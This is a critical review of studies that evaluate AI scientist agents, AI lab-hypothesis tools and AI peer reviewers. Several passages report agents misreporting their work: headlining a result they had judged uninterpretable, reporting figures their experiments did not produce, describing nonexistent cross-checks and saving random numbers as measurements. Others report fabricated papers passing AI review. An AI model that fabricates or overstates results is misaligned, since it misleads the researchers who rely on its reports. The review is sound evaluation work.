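Analysis accounts for 21% of the labels, the most of any stage, followed by writing with 15% and execution and self-review with 14% each. These shares depend partly on how many patterns the experts defined for each stage. Writing has only four, but each appeared in 60% of the runs on average, the highest rate of any stage. The labels mark the stage where a failure became visible, so some writing failures may have started with a bad choice of metric during planning.

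In one run, the conclusion went too far even though its numbers were accurate. The agent tested whether a simple model could predict a building's heating and cooling needs as well as a neural network. It downloaded real energy data, kept the later period for testing and trained both models. The simple model's error was 22.4% lower. But the network explained less than 8% of the variation in the data, and the agent itself noted that such networks typically explain over 60%, so the network had almost certainly failed to train.

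The simple model's win over a broken network is no evidence that it could match a working one. In its own review, the agent called the headline finding "therefore uninterpretable", but it then opened the abstract with the 22.4% figure instead of retraining the network, which would have been easy.

In another run, an agent added a new component to an object detector and reported a 9.8-fold improvement. The score had risen from 0.015 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the detector hardly worked with or without the component.

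Other runs do report numbers that their experiments did not produce. GPT-5-mini studied how much energy a small neural network saves when half of its connections are removed. Its results file listed 1,191.4 picojoules for the reduced network, the same as for the full one. The agent reported about 596 because it had halved the figure, assuming that missing connections use no energy. An automated grader gave full marks to a run in which DeepSeek V4 Pro described a cross-check against 44 passages from historical texts, although its code contained only 21 scores that the model had assigned itself.

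### How far to trust the failure rates

On average, the judge found 16 of the 45 patterns in each run. Some of these findings probably result from its instructions, which required its analysis of an ordinary run to list at least 28 faults, with a minimum for every stage. The software rejected any analysis that fell short and required at least five more faults than before. A judge with such a quota will tend to find faults even in a careful study.

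The experts confirmed most of the labels, which is somewhat reassuring, but they used the same rubric and labelled the same 50 runs they had used to refine the definitions. Fei and colleagues also report agreement only for all patterns combined, and they consider the patterns that require judging the agent's reasoning less reliable. The most common pattern, leaving a known flaw uncorrected, is one of these. I would therefore read 82.5% as "very often" rather than as a precise rate.

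The quota may also make the agents look more alike than they are. If nearly every run must yield 28 faults, a careful agent and a careless one will both get long lists. The number of labels per agent ranged only from 1,396 for Opus 4.8 to 1,818 for Qwen3.7-max. Fei and colleagues take this similarity as a sign that all current models share an underlying weakness in checking their own work and acting on what they find. Their examples fit this idea, but the similar totals add little support.

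### Differences between agents

The rate of invented results differed greatly between models despite the quota. The judge found them in 3 of 100 runs each for Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, and in 36 of 100 for Qwen3.7-max. All three models ran in the Claude Code framework, so the framework can't explain the gap. The judge was also a Claude model and might have been more lenient with Claude models, but it had to support each fault with evidence from the files, which limits the possible effect of this bias.

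In ResearchArena, each model ran in its own company's framework, so that audit can't separate the model's influence from the framework's. Comparing results across the studies again points to the model. Codex with GPT-5.4 had the fewest papers with faulty references in ResearchArena, at 8%, while Codex with the smaller GPT-5-mini had the most runs with invented or untraceable sources in AutoResearchEval, at 61%. The definitions and tasks differ, but the gap is too large to support a general claim that Codex reports faithfully.

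A reader therefore can't apply one error rate to all papers by AI scientist systems, because the rate depends on the model and changes over time. For agents based on Claude, the three studies give rates of 80% in 2025, 31% with Opus 4.6 and 3% with Opus 4.8. These figures don't form a proper trend, because Chen and colleagues included invalid results, Zhang and colleagues included wrong settings, and the 3% covers only invented measurements, tables and charts. Invention has probably become rarer in the strongest models, but by much less than a fall from 80% to 3%.

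However, exaggerated findings and unsupported conclusions were among the ten most common patterns for all eight agents, including the strongest. Fei and colleagues doubt that better models alone will remove unsupported claims. They argue that the agents could already compare their reports with their files but weren't required to. Their study didn't include an agent that had to make this comparison before finishing, so it can't show how much such a rule would help.

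Faithful reporting also doesn't guarantee a useful study. In ResearchArena, 5% of Codex's papers had mismatches, compared with 31% of Claude Code's, but 41% of Codex's papers had underpowered experiments, compared with 26% of Claude Code's. If the two faults occur independently, 56% of Codex's papers would be free of both (0.95 × 0.59), compared with 51% of Claude Code's (0.69 × 0.74) and 4% of Kimi Code's (0.23 × 0.18). On this rough estimate, Codex and Claude Code are about equal.

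## Laboratory tests of hypotheses proposed by AI

An agent that runs its experiments in code can also make up the results, as Kimi Code did when it saved random numbers as measurements. This is harder in experiments on living cells, because a person or a robot handles the cells and an instrument records what happens. But laboratory tests are slow and expensive, so researchers must choose a few of a system's hypotheses to test. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) note that laboratories have confirmed findings from several AI systems, but call the full loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis "still often anecdotal".

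### Who decides what

In May 2026, *Nature* published papers on two AI tools for scientists, Google's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin. In Co-Scientist, some language-model agents propose hypotheses from the literature and simulated debates, and others review, rank and revise them. Co-Scientist doesn't perform or analyse experiments (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, *Kosmos*, 2025). Robin also proposes hypotheses, but it can analyse the data that people collect in the laboratory.

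Kosmos, from the company Edison Scientific, only analyses data that people have already collected. *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for studying yeast, built mostly at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. This system goes furthest in automating laboratory work, since robots carry out most of its experiments.

| Decision or task | Robin | Kosmos | Chalmers yeast system |
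|---|---|---|---|
| Research goal | People name a disease | People supply a question and a dataset | People fix the kind of hypothesis |
| Hypotheses | System | System | System |
| What to test | People, guided by the system's ranking | System | System, after a safety check by people |
| Detailed protocol | People, from the system's outline | People, before the run | System, within a fixed format |
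| Physical work | People | People, before the run | Robots, with some manual help |
| Data analysis | System, and people repeat it | System | System |

A successful experiment tests all these choices together. If a pharmacologist picks the five most promising drugs from a list of thirty and three of them work, she deserves some of the credit.

### Three of five leukaemia drugs

The Google team used Co-Scientist to look for existing drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia, a cancer of the blood and bone marrow. People chose five of the 30 candidates to test on leukaemia cells, and three gave some positive result.

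The tests suggest that the drugs act against leukaemia cells in a dish, which is a useful first step, but they do not show that the drugs spare healthy cells or that a patient could tolerate an effective dose. According to Nature Asia (2026), the researchers say such treatments still need preclinical tests and clinical trials.

It is harder to say what the result shows about Co-Scientist, because we need to know how many comparable drugs would have passed the same test. Many substances harm cancer cells in a dish if the dose is high enough. Suppose that 30% of comparable drugs would pass (I have invented this rate). The probability that three or more of five pass by chance is then

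10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.16.

A list with no special merit would therefore do at least this well about one time in six. The answer depends heavily on the invented rate:

| Share of comparable drugs that would pass | Chance that three or more of five pass |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 5.8% |
| 30% | 16% |
| 50% | 50% |

The result is impressive if only one comparable drug in ten would pass, but close to worthless as evidence about the system if half would. A generous definition of success also raises the pass rate. For example, a drug with a 10% chance of working on each of three types of leukaemia cell has a 27% chance of working on at least one, if the results are independent.

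One criticism of the study is that it did not compare Co-Scientist's candidates with those of specialised drug-repurposing methods. These methods also look for new uses for existing drugs, for example by searching networks of known links between drugs, genes and diseases. A fair comparison would test the top candidates from each method in the same assay, preferably with laboratory staff who don't know which method proposed which drug. It would also help to test a few drugs drawn at random from Co-Scientist's list of 30, to show how much the human selection contributed.

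Such a comparison would have to be much larger than the original experiment. If 60% of Co-Scientist's candidates and 30% of a rival's would really pass, the power formula for two arms gives

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.7) / 0.3² ≈ 39 drugs per method.

With five drugs per method, the difference would not be statistically significant even if three drugs from one method passed and none from the other did (p = 0.17 by Fisher's exact test). Cost is an understandable reason not to test nearly eighty drugs, but it doesn't make the smaller experiment more informative.

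Co-Scientist can be defended in part because it is meant to be a general assistant. Both teams stress that their systems work with researchers and keep a scientist in the loop, according to Nature Asia. In its Japanese press release, Nature Asia (2026) also credits Co-Scientist with finding new drug targets for liver fibrosis and explaining a genetic mechanism behind antibiotic resistance. A tool that covers such varied problems might be worth having even if a specialised method chooses better leukaemia drugs. But the five tests don't show which tool a laboratory should use to repurpose a drug.

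Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) describes the hypotheses in both papers as largely straightforward, such as "this drug will work for that". These are easy to test, but a positive result supports the choice of drug more than the system's reasoning, because the drug can work for a different reason from the one the system gave.

### Robin and an eye disease

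The fullest public account of Robin's work is the preprint that preceded the *Nature* paper. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave the system the name of a disease as input: dry age-related macular degeneration, the leading cause of irreversible sight loss in developed countries. Robin reviewed 151 papers and proposed ten disease mechanisms, each with a laboratory test. A language model compared the proposals in pairs, and the winning proposal concerned the retinal pigment epithelium. Cells in this layer engulf and digest worn-out pieces of the eye's light-sensitive cells, a process called phagocytosis, but do this less well in people with the disease. Robin proposed finding a drug that makes them engulf more.

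Robin then reviewed about 400 more papers and ranked 30 candidate drugs. The researchers tested the top five, including one combination of two substances. For the assay, Robin had suggested feeding the cells pieces of real photoreceptors, but the researchers used *E. coli* beads because they were available. When the literature gave several concentrations for a drug, they used the highest.

They treated a standard line of retinal cells with a drug for an hour, added the beads and waited three more hours. The beads glow only in acidic surroundings, such as the compartments where cells digest what they swallow. A flow cytometer then passed the cells through a laser one at a time and recorded how brightly each one glowed.

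The main control was a group of cells that received only DMSO, the solvent used to dissolve the drugs, so the solvent can't explain a difference. A dye marked dead cells so the analysis could exclude them, and cells without beads provided a measure of background glow. Even with these controls, a drug that made the digestive compartments more acidic might brighten the beads without making the cells swallow more of them. Cells that take up more bacterial beads also might not take up more photoreceptor debris, which is the task that matters in the eye.

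In the first round, the promising drug was Y-27632, a laboratory compound that blocks ROCK, an enzyme that helps control a cell's internal skeleton. Robin then proposed more candidates, and the researchers tested ten of them. The best was ripasudil, another ROCK inhibitor, which doctors in Japan already use to treat glaucoma.

In Robin's analysis, ripasudil raised phagocytosis to 7.5 times the level in the solvent control. In a human analysis of the same data, the figure was 1.75 times. The human analyst also subtracted the background glow, but there was little of it, so this probably doesn't explain the gap. Clinical Laboratory International (2026) reports that human analysts confirmed Robin's data analysis, but in the preprint, at least, they confirmed only the direction of ripasudil's effect, not its size. A 75% increase may still be worth pursuing, but it is a much weaker result than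 a 650% increase.

Ripasudil also did better than Y-27632, and Ghareeb and colleagues take this as a sign that Robin can improve its hypotheses from one round to the next. But they used ripasudil at 100 micromolar and Y-27632 at 20, and they acknowledge that a definitive comparison would need other doses and longer incubation. Ripasudil was the best of the ten tested, so its measured effect is probably somewhat too high.

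The experiment gives reasonable evidence that ripasudil makes this cell line take up more beads. The second round adds little evidence about Robin, because once one ROCK inhibitor had worked, another was an obvious candidate. A pharmacologist who saw the first round's results might well have chosen ripasudil. The researchers could have measured Robin's contribution by asking several pharmacologists for ten drugs each and testing them alongside Robin's.

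On average, 7.25 of the ten drugs that Robin's judging model ranked highest were also in the experts' top ten, more than twice as many as random selection would give. But the researchers had used expert comparisons to write the model's instructions, so some agreement was to be expected. When given the same comparison again, the model made the same choice 88% of the time, while the experts did so 61% of the time. Neither result measures how often the highly ranked drugs work.

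### How new was the finding?

Ghareeb and colleagues write that nobody had previously proposed ripasudil for dry macular degeneration. This is a narrow claim, and their own paper cites a good deal of nearby work:

| Claim | Earlier work that Ghareeb and colleagues cite |
|---|---|
| A ROCK inhibitor can help retinal cells engulf material | Earlier studies showed this for Y-27632, including one on cells from human donors |
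| ROCK inhibitors might treat diseases of the retina | Researchers had suggested them for wet macular degeneration, in which abnormal blood vessels grow |
| ROCK inhibitors might treat the dry form by increasing phagocytosis | None; they say Robin was the first to propose it |

The literature Robin searched included the donor-cell study, and Ghareeb and colleagues trace the choice of Y-27632 to that study. They present this as a strength because Robin connected facts that were already in print, which seems to be how much drug repurposing works. But the result is less surprising because published experiments had already tested the most important biological step. A laboratory assay can't settle the dispute over novelty, since ripasudil would have the same effect on the cells no matter when it was proposed.

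Robin also suggested a follow-up experiment to see which genes change their activity when cells receive Y-27632. The activity of *ABCA1*, a gene for a protein that pumps fats out of cells, rose threefold. Ghareeb and colleagues call it a possible new drug target, but say further work must show whether the changes are specific to Y-27632 or happen whenever phagocytosis increases. The comparison involved only six samples and doesn't show whether the rise in *ABCA1* activity helps the cells. Blocking the pump and measuring phagocytosis again would be a more direct test.

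### Checking 102 statements from Kosmos

Mitchener and colleagues tried to measure how accurate Kosmos usually is at analyses like Robin's of ripasudil. Kosmos works on a dataset for up to 12 hours. In an average run, it reads about 1,500 papers and writes about 42,000 lines of code. Every statement in its reports cites either a publication or the code behind it.

The researchers extracted 102 statements from three reports they considered representative and asked expert scientists to judge each one. The experts, who did not see Kosmos's code or citations, had to reproduce each statement with their own analysis or find support for it in the literature. If an expert was unsure because a statement was unclear, the researchers clarified it and asked again.

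| Kind of statement | Judged accurate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 (85.5%) | 74–92% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 (82.1%) | 64–92% |
| Interpretation | 11 of 19 (57.9%) | 36–77% |
| All | 81 of 102 (79.4%) | 71–86% |

Mitchener and colleagues give the percentages. The counts are the ones that fit all four percentages, and the intervals are calculated from those counts. The check was fairly demanding because the experts couldn't see the original code, so they couldn't simply approve a plausible script. But statements from the same report may share a mistake, so 102 statements from three reports provide less information than 102 unrelated statements would, and the true intervals are wider.

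The low figure for interpretation matters most. Each of the three or four discoveries in a typical report rests on about 25 claims. At 79.4% accuracy, about five would be wrong, and those are more likely to be interpretations of the data. Mitchener and colleagues think Kosmos tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones, and evaluators noted that it makes excessively strong claims. Fei and colleagues found the same tendency in computational research agents.

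In one of the Kosmos studies, the system calculated correctly but drew too strong a conclusion. It analysed data from the brains of 17 mice, some of which had entered a cold, torpor-like state that protects against brain injury. Kosmos found that the cold brains contained more of certain nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA, and concluded that the cells were recycling old material. Its estimates for the top 15 substances matched the original researchers' almost perfectly (R² = 0.998). Both had analysed the same measurements, so the match confirms Kosmos's calculations but doesn't replicate the mouse experiment.

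Kosmos also concluded that the cells were not making the nucleotides from scratch. The dataset couldn't establish this because it recorded how much of each substance was present at one moment, not how fast the cells were producing it. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge the problem.

The most ambitious example from Kosmos concerns neurons that are vulnerable in ageing and Alzheimer's disease. Kosmos found that a family of genes, the flippases, becomes less active in these neurons as mice age. It proposed that this loss exposes a signal on the cell surface that prompts immune cells to engulf the neuron. A second mouse dataset showed the same pattern, though more weakly, and human data showed a similar trend, so the pattern is less likely to be a quirk of the first dataset. But nobody tested the proposed cause, for example by restoring the genes' activity in old mice and counting the surviving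 neurons.

People also partly determined what counted as a discovery. In a study of proteins in Alzheimer's disease, they chose the report from the eighth cycle over the one from the thirty-fifth, wrote new titles and summaries for its findings, and had Kosmos produce a final report from these. This is a sensible way to use a tool, but the published discovery isn't simply what Kosmos would have reported by itself.

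### Nine hypotheses about yeast

Ross King, one of the researchers behind the Chalmers system, and his colleagues built a predecessor, the robot scientist Adam, in 2009. King says in Robohub's *What I've learned from 25 years of automated science* that Adam discovered new facts about yeast metabolism, which the researchers then verified by hand.

The new system generates most of its hypotheses with logic software and a statistical model, rather than directly with a language model. The logic software searches about 60,000 facts about yeast for patterns, and the statistical model links those patterns to the amounts of amino acids inside the cells. This produced 1,933 hypotheses. For each amino acid, the system took the hypothesis with the highest weight, such as "cells with less arginine resist caffeine better". GPT-4o then planned an experiment, chose the best of several versions and turned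 it into machine-readable instructions.

Robots filled the wells of each plate, grew the yeast for 20 hours, measured its growth and prepared samples for a mass spectrometer, which identified the substances inside the cells. Software analysed the results. People prepared the stock solutions and reference samples, occasionally moved plates, carried files between computers that weren't connected, and checked each plan for safety. They had also defined the kind of experiment in advance. Each experiment tested whether adding an amino acid or similar nutrient to yeast under chemical stress made it grow better or worse than the separate effects of the nutrient and the stress would suggest.

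| Prediction | Effect on stressed yeast | Did the nutrient build up inside the cells, as predicted? |
|---|---|---|
| Arginine lowers resistance to caffeine | As predicted | Yes |
| Glutamate lowers resistance to spermine | As predicted | Unclear |
| Glutamate lowers resistance to formic acid | Opposite | Unclear |
| Glutamine raises resistance to acetic acid | Opposite | Not significantly |
| Lysine lowers resistance to concentrated sugar | Opposite | Yes |
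| Arginine raises resistance to lithium | No clear effect | Yes |
| Proline raises resistance to lactic acid | No clear effect | Yes |
| Aminoadipate raises resistance to formic acid | As predicted | No, it fell |
| Proline lowers resistance to formic acid | No clear effect | Unclear |

Only the first hypothesis was right about both the build-up and the effect. Three of the six clear effects went in the predicted direction, the average result of guessing, but six is far too few to show that the system was only guessing. The system produced the aminoadipate hypothesis in a second cycle, using data from an earlier formic acid experiment to choose a new substance.

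Brunnsåker and colleagues deserve credit for publishing all nine results and for giving every new experiment a negative control. The system automatically chose the control, a second amino acid that its model did not associate with the hypothesis. For instance, glutamine made yeast more sensitive to acetic acid, but the control, leucine, had about an equally strong effect, so the effect wasn't specific to glutamine.

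These controls also supply some of the comparison missing from the leukaemia study. The control amino acid had a statistically significant effect on the stressed yeast in all of the first seven experiments, while the predicted amino acid had one in only five. Amino acids evidently often affect stressed yeast, so finding an interaction is not in itself evidence that the system chose well. Even in the caffeine experiment, where the prediction succeeded, the control also reduced growth, by 32% at 5 millimolar. Arginine reduced it by 19% per millimolar, or about 65% when compounded to the same dose. Most of the controls were the same amino acid, alanine, so a better comparison would use many random pairs of amino acids and stressors.

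The ninth hypothesis needed no new experiment because proline had been the control in the aminoadipate study. The database already contained the relevant measurements, which showed no loss of resistance, so the system could give the hypothesis a low priority. Robin and Co-Scientist can't do this as easily when they search the published literature, because failed experiments seldom appear there. According to Clinical Laboratory International, both *Nature* papers call for better access to negative results.

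## Review by the system itself and by other AI reviewers

Laboratory tests are far too slow to screen papers that an agent can produce for about $9 each. A language model can review papers almost as cheaply as another model writes them, so some AI scientist systems include a reviewer. The best-documented one is part of The AI Scientist, and it reviews the finished paper without access to the code, data or logs.

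Lu and colleagues built the current version of the reviewer on OpenAI's o4-mini. The model receives the paper and the NeurIPS conference's reviewer guidelines. It lists strengths and weaknesses, scores the paper's soundness, presentation and contribution, gives an overall score from 1 to 10 and recommends acceptance or rejection. It reviews each paper five times. The model then takes the role of an area chair, the senior researcher who weighs the reviews at a conference. It reads all five reviews, looks for a consensus and makes the final decision.

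A language model's output varies from run to run, so repeating the review reduces the effect of luck. If a single review has a 40% chance of catching a fault, at least one of five reviews will catch it 92% of the time (1 − 0.6⁵). Repetition does not help with faults that the model never detects.

### Agreement with past conference decisions

Lu and colleagues validated the reviewer by comparing its decisions with those of ICLR, a leading machine learning conference that publishes both its acceptances and rejections. One sample contained 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024. The decisions on these papers might have been in the model's training data, so the researchers also used a sample from 2025, after that data ended.

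Conferences reject most submissions, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have been right about 65% of the older papers. Balanced accuracy removes this advantage:

balanced accuracy = (share of accepted papers it accepts + share of rejected papers it rejects) / 2.

The automated reviewer scored 69% on the older papers and 66% on those from 2025. Rejecting every paper would score 50%, the same as guessing. For a human comparison, Lu and colleagues used an experiment at NeurIPS 2021, in which the organisers sent about 10% of submissions to two separate committees.

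| Reviewer | Accepts accepted papers | Accepts rejected papers | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated reviewer, 2017–2024 | 83% | 45% | 69% |
| Automated reviewer, 2025 | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| Second human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | 48% | 17% | 66% |

Sakana AI writes that the automated reviewer "matches human performance". Its balanced accuracy does match, but it tends to make the opposite error. Human committees often rejected papers that another committee had accepted, while the automated reviewer accepted about half of the papers that the conference had rejected. Wrongly accepting papers is the worse error for a system that produces them in large numbers. With a stricter passing score, the reviewer might make fewer of these errors, but it would also reject more good papers.

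Lu and colleagues also report that the automated reviewer beat the human committees on the F1 score, scoring 0.67 to their 0.49 on the 2025 papers. F1 combines the share of accepted papers that a reviewer also accepts with the share of the reviewer's acceptances that are correct. It tends to rise with the proportion of accepted papers in the sample, which was 44% for 2025. A reviewer that accepted every 2025 paper would have scored 0.61, so the lead over the human committees means little. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the two conferences had different papers and that the comparison isn't exact.

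The larger problem is that a conference decision doesn't show whether an experiment was sound. Conferences reject sound studies for being unoriginal and accept flawed ones when no reviewer notices the flaw. The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* reports that GPTZero searched 4,841 papers accepted for NeurIPS 2025 and found at least 100 invented citations in 51 of them. GPTZero sells a tool for checking citations, so it had an interest in finding invented ones. At least three reviewers had assessed each paper, and an invented citation is much easier to catch than an overlap between training and test data.

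One could test a reviewer directly by planting known faults in sound studies and measuring how often its verdict changes. Suppose the mushroom researcher writes two papers, one in which she chose the shade of grey on the validation set and one in which she chose it on the test set. A useful reviewer would accept the first more often. But if she writes in both that she used the validation set, a reviewer that sees only the manuscript can't tell them apart, even if it agrees with past ICLR decisions.

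### Three papers at a workshop

Human reviewers have also judged papers from The AI Scientist's second version. Its developers submitted three manuscripts, which they had picked but not edited, to "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", a workshop at ICLR 2025 that welcomes negative results. Workshops run alongside a conference and usually accept more preliminary work. ICLR's leadership and the workshop's organisers agreed to the test, and an ethics board approved it. The workshop's reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions might be AI-generated, but not which ones, and they could decline to review such papers.

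One of the three, the study of a training penalty described earlier, received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10. Its average of 6.33 was above the workshop's average acceptance threshold, and the organisers said they would very likely have accepted it. The other two papers fell short. The developers withdrew the successful paper, as they had agreed before submitting it, because they didn't want to set a precedent for publishing fully automated research before scientists had settled how to disclose and evaluate it.

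The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. The system also had three attempts. If each paper had only a one-in-three chance, at least one would be accepted 70% of the time (1 − (2/3)³). Still, the system wrote a paper without human editing that three reviewers considered good enough for a workshop, which was an achievement for 2025.

The acceptance is much weaker evidence that the experiment was sound. In *The AI Scientist-v2*, the developers list the faults they found when they examined the paper and its code:

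| Fault | Could a reader of the paper find it? |
|---|---|
| About 57% overlap between the training and test sets | No, it was in the code |
| The penalty applied to the input embeddings, but the text suggested the hidden states | Probably not |
| A caption misinterpreted the validation loss | Yes |
| A figure showed one network clearly beating another, contrary to the text | Yes |
| One network's 100% accuracy came mostly from an easy task | Only by suspecting it; the developers ran more tests |
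| No citation of the 1997 paper that introduced the type of network used | Yes |

The two reviews that the developers had permission to print mention none of these faults. The reviewers reasonably ask for a better explanation of the penalty and for experiments on more kinds of networks and tasks.

The second fault misled at least one reviewer. The reviewer who gave the 7 described the penalty as acting on the hidden state, which is the network's running memory of the sequence, but it acted on the input embeddings, the numbers that represent each symbol. The highest score therefore went to a method the system hadn't tested. This reviewer was fairly confident and praised the baseline and the ablations. The other printed review gave a 6 with a confidence of 2, which on the workshop's scale means the reviewer quite likely did not understand central parts of the paper.

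The developers reviewed all three papers themselves and judged none good enough for the main conference. They considered the successful one a borderline acceptance for the workshop, despite its faults. That seems generous, since the overlap undermines the paper's main comparison.

### What a pass is worth

Zhang and colleagues audited the 117 agent-written papers in ResearchArena and scored them with the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which reads only the manuscript. They also tested this tool on 200 human-written papers submitted to ICLR 2025, 100 that the conference had accepted and 100 that it had rejected. The tool returns a score and comments but no decision, so they read every review and judged whether it amounted to an acceptance. By their reading, the tool accepted 76% of the accepted papers and 52% of the rejected ones.

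Suppose that 10% of the papers by an AI scientist system are sound, and that the tool treats sound papers as it treated accepted ones and unsound papers as it treated rejected ones. Of 1,000 papers, 100 are sound and 76 of those pass. Of the 900 unsound papers, 468 pass. The chance that a paper with a pass is sound is therefore

76 / (76 + 468) ≈ 0.14, or 14%.

The pass raised the chance from 10% to 14%. With only 100 papers in each group, the 95% interval is roughly 12% to 17%. The same calculation for the other reviewers gives the following results.

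| Reviewer | Factor by which a pass multiplies the odds | Chance of soundness after a pass | Chance after a rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Agentic Reviewer | 1.5 | 14% | 5% |
| The AI Scientist's reviewer, 2025 papers | 1.6 | 15% | 4% |
| Human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | 2.8 | 24% | 7% |

Both AI reviewers are lenient, so a rejection from either is stronger evidence than a pass. In this table, a human pass is better evidence of soundness than an AI pass, but a paper that passes human review is still more likely to be unsound than sound.

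The starting figure of 10% is an assumption. If half of the papers were sound, a pass from the Stanford tool would raise the chance that a paper is sound from 50% to 59%. Treating acceptance as soundness is a bigger simplification, and the true factor could be higher or lower than 1.5. The factor is probably close to 1 for faults that exist only in the code.

The tool's scores also barely separated accepted human-written papers from rejected ones. Accepted papers averaged 5.59 and rejected ones 5.34, a gap of 0.25 points. Human reviewers gave the same papers averages of 6.54 and 5.02, a gap of 1.52. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the tool, because the human scores helped decide which papers the conference accepted.

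The same objection applies to a larger comparison by Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*. They measured how well average human and AI review scores predicted the final decisions on 8,015 ICLR 2026 submissions, each with at least one human and one AI-generated review. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the human scores reached 0.82 and the AI scores 0.71. AI reviews therefore carry some information about the decision, though some of them may have influenced it.

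The Stanford tool gave Claude Code's ResearchArena papers an average score of 5.45, about level with human submissions at 5.42. This is weak evidence of quality, because the tool had scored rejected human papers almost as high. By Zhang and colleagues' reading, it accepted 41% of Claude Code's papers, 13% of Codex's and 5% of Kimi Code's. Codex's papers matched their files far more often than Claude Code's did, so the tool's scores evidently reflected something other than faithful reporting. When AI reviewers could open the files, the average score fell for all three agents.

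### Unsound papers that AI reviewers accepted

*BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested AI reviewers on deliberately unsound papers. GPT-5 wrote papers about experiments that nobody had run, and three other OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) reviewed them. Jiang and colleagues set two passing scores by having the same models review 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025. They chose the stricter score, 7 out of 10, to match the conference's 32% acceptance rate. The second was 6.67, where they estimated that a real paper had at least an even chance of acceptance by people.

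The fabricated papers fell into six groups that differed in how they presented their false results. In the least successful group, 32% reached the strict mark and 49% the lower one. In the most successful group, the figures were 67% and 82%.

If about 32% of real submissions reach the strict mark, the fabricated papers in every group reached it at least as often. In the most successful group they passed about twice as often as real submissions, so a pass would be evidence that a paper was fabricated. The test's design is partly responsible for the failure, because a reviewer that sees only the manuscript cannot check an invented number against the output of an experiment. But many AI reviewers also see only the manuscript.

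In the abstract of the conference version, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2026) give the highest acceptance rate as 18%, whereas the earlier version gives 82%. The 18% may be a slip, since it is 100 minus 82 and even the lowest rate in the earlier version was 32%. Both versions report that the reviewers often raised concerns about a paper's integrity and still gave it an accepting score.

In the 2025 version, at least one of the three models raised such a concern about 31% to 52% of the fabricated papers, depending on the group. When o3 raised a concern, it still gave an accepting score in 26% to 52% of cases, so a program that uses only the scores would miss these warnings.

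Asking the models directly about fabrication didn't help much. On a set of 50 real and 50 fabricated papers, their accuracy ranged from 45% to 67%, compared with 50% for guessing. When o3 had no other task, it flagged 98% of the fabricated papers, but also 84% of the real ones. All three reviewing models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

Even a paper without false results can benefit from a reviewer's taste in writing. Baumann and colleagues had a language model rewrite 60 ICLR 2026 submissions without improving the science, and the scores from AI reviewers rose by 0.45 points on average. That is more than the 0.25-point gap between accepted and rejected papers in the Stanford test, although the reviewers were different. Ananya (2026) reported on the issue for Science News in *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*, noting that AI might help with the crisis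 in peer review but has problems of its own.

The effect of rewriting also bears on one of Sakana AI's main claims. Lu and colleagues had their automated reviewer score papers that The AI Scientist wrote with older and newer language models, and the scores rose with the models' release dates. Sakana AI calls this a scaling law and infers that future versions will be substantially more capable. Newer models probably run better experiments, but they also write better, and a reviewer that sees only the manuscript can't separate the two improvements. Having one model write up all the experiments would have been a useful control.

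### Shared information and shared blind spots

A reviewer can repeat an author's mistake because it has the same information or because it thinks in a similar way.

The first problem affects people as well as software, as the undetected overlap in the workshop paper showed.

The second problem is specific to reviewers that resemble the author. Suppose there are 100 kinds of fault, and a language model always recognises 70 of them and never recognises the other 30. It writes a paper, checks its work and repairs every fault it recognises. Any remaining faults are among the 30 kinds it never recognises, so the same model will find none of them when it reviews the paper, even though it would look like a good reviewer on papers by other authors. A different reviewer that recognises an unrelated set of 70 kinds would catch about 21 of the 30.

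Real models aren't this consistent, and a fresh copy with a reviewer's instructions can notice things the author overlooked. But similar models trained on similar text probably share some blind spots. In Baumann and colleagues' simulation, AI reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.49 with one another and only 0.15 with human scores. Some of the agreement among AI reviewers could reflect real quality that human scores, which are noisy, don't capture.

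The wording of the reviews suggests that AI reviewers' comments are also partly habitual. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 22% of the papers, whatever their subject, while the most common phrases in the conference's own reviews appeared in fewer than 1%. AI reviews of the same paper were also more alike than human ones, so a second AI review usually adds less than a second human review.

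When reviewers make the same mistakes, a system can gain less confidence from additional passing reviews. If two reviewers with the Stanford tool's error rates made their mistakes independently, passing both would raise the chance that the work is sound from 10% to 19%. If they always agreed, the second review would add nothing, and the chance would stay at 14%, where it was after the first.

In *BadScientist*, an OpenAI model wrote the fabricated papers, and all the reviewers were OpenAI models too. This may have helped the papers in review, but we can't tell, because Jiang and colleagues didn't have another company's models review them.

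### Reviews that name the right faults

AI reviewers often find real faults. In the shadow evaluations, the agents' reviewing model identified several that the human graders later raised. Baumann and colleagues, who oppose AI-written reviews, describe a trial at AAAI 2026, another large AI conference. The trial supplied AI reviews alongside human ones. In a survey, participants preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors and raising points they hadn't considered. But they also judged the AI reviews more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors.

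Inside Higher Ed's *AI Article Review “Better Than Humans at Their Best”* (2026) reports an even more favourable result. Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard run a service that pays reviewers to comment on drafts before journal submission. They had Claude Opus write a review to compare with each of 134 human reviews from the service. GPT-5.5 judged the AI review better in every pair. Three former journal editors assessed ten of the pairs and preferred the AI review 87% of the time. King had no obvious reason to favour this outcome, since he had expected the study to justify human reviewing, and thus his own service.

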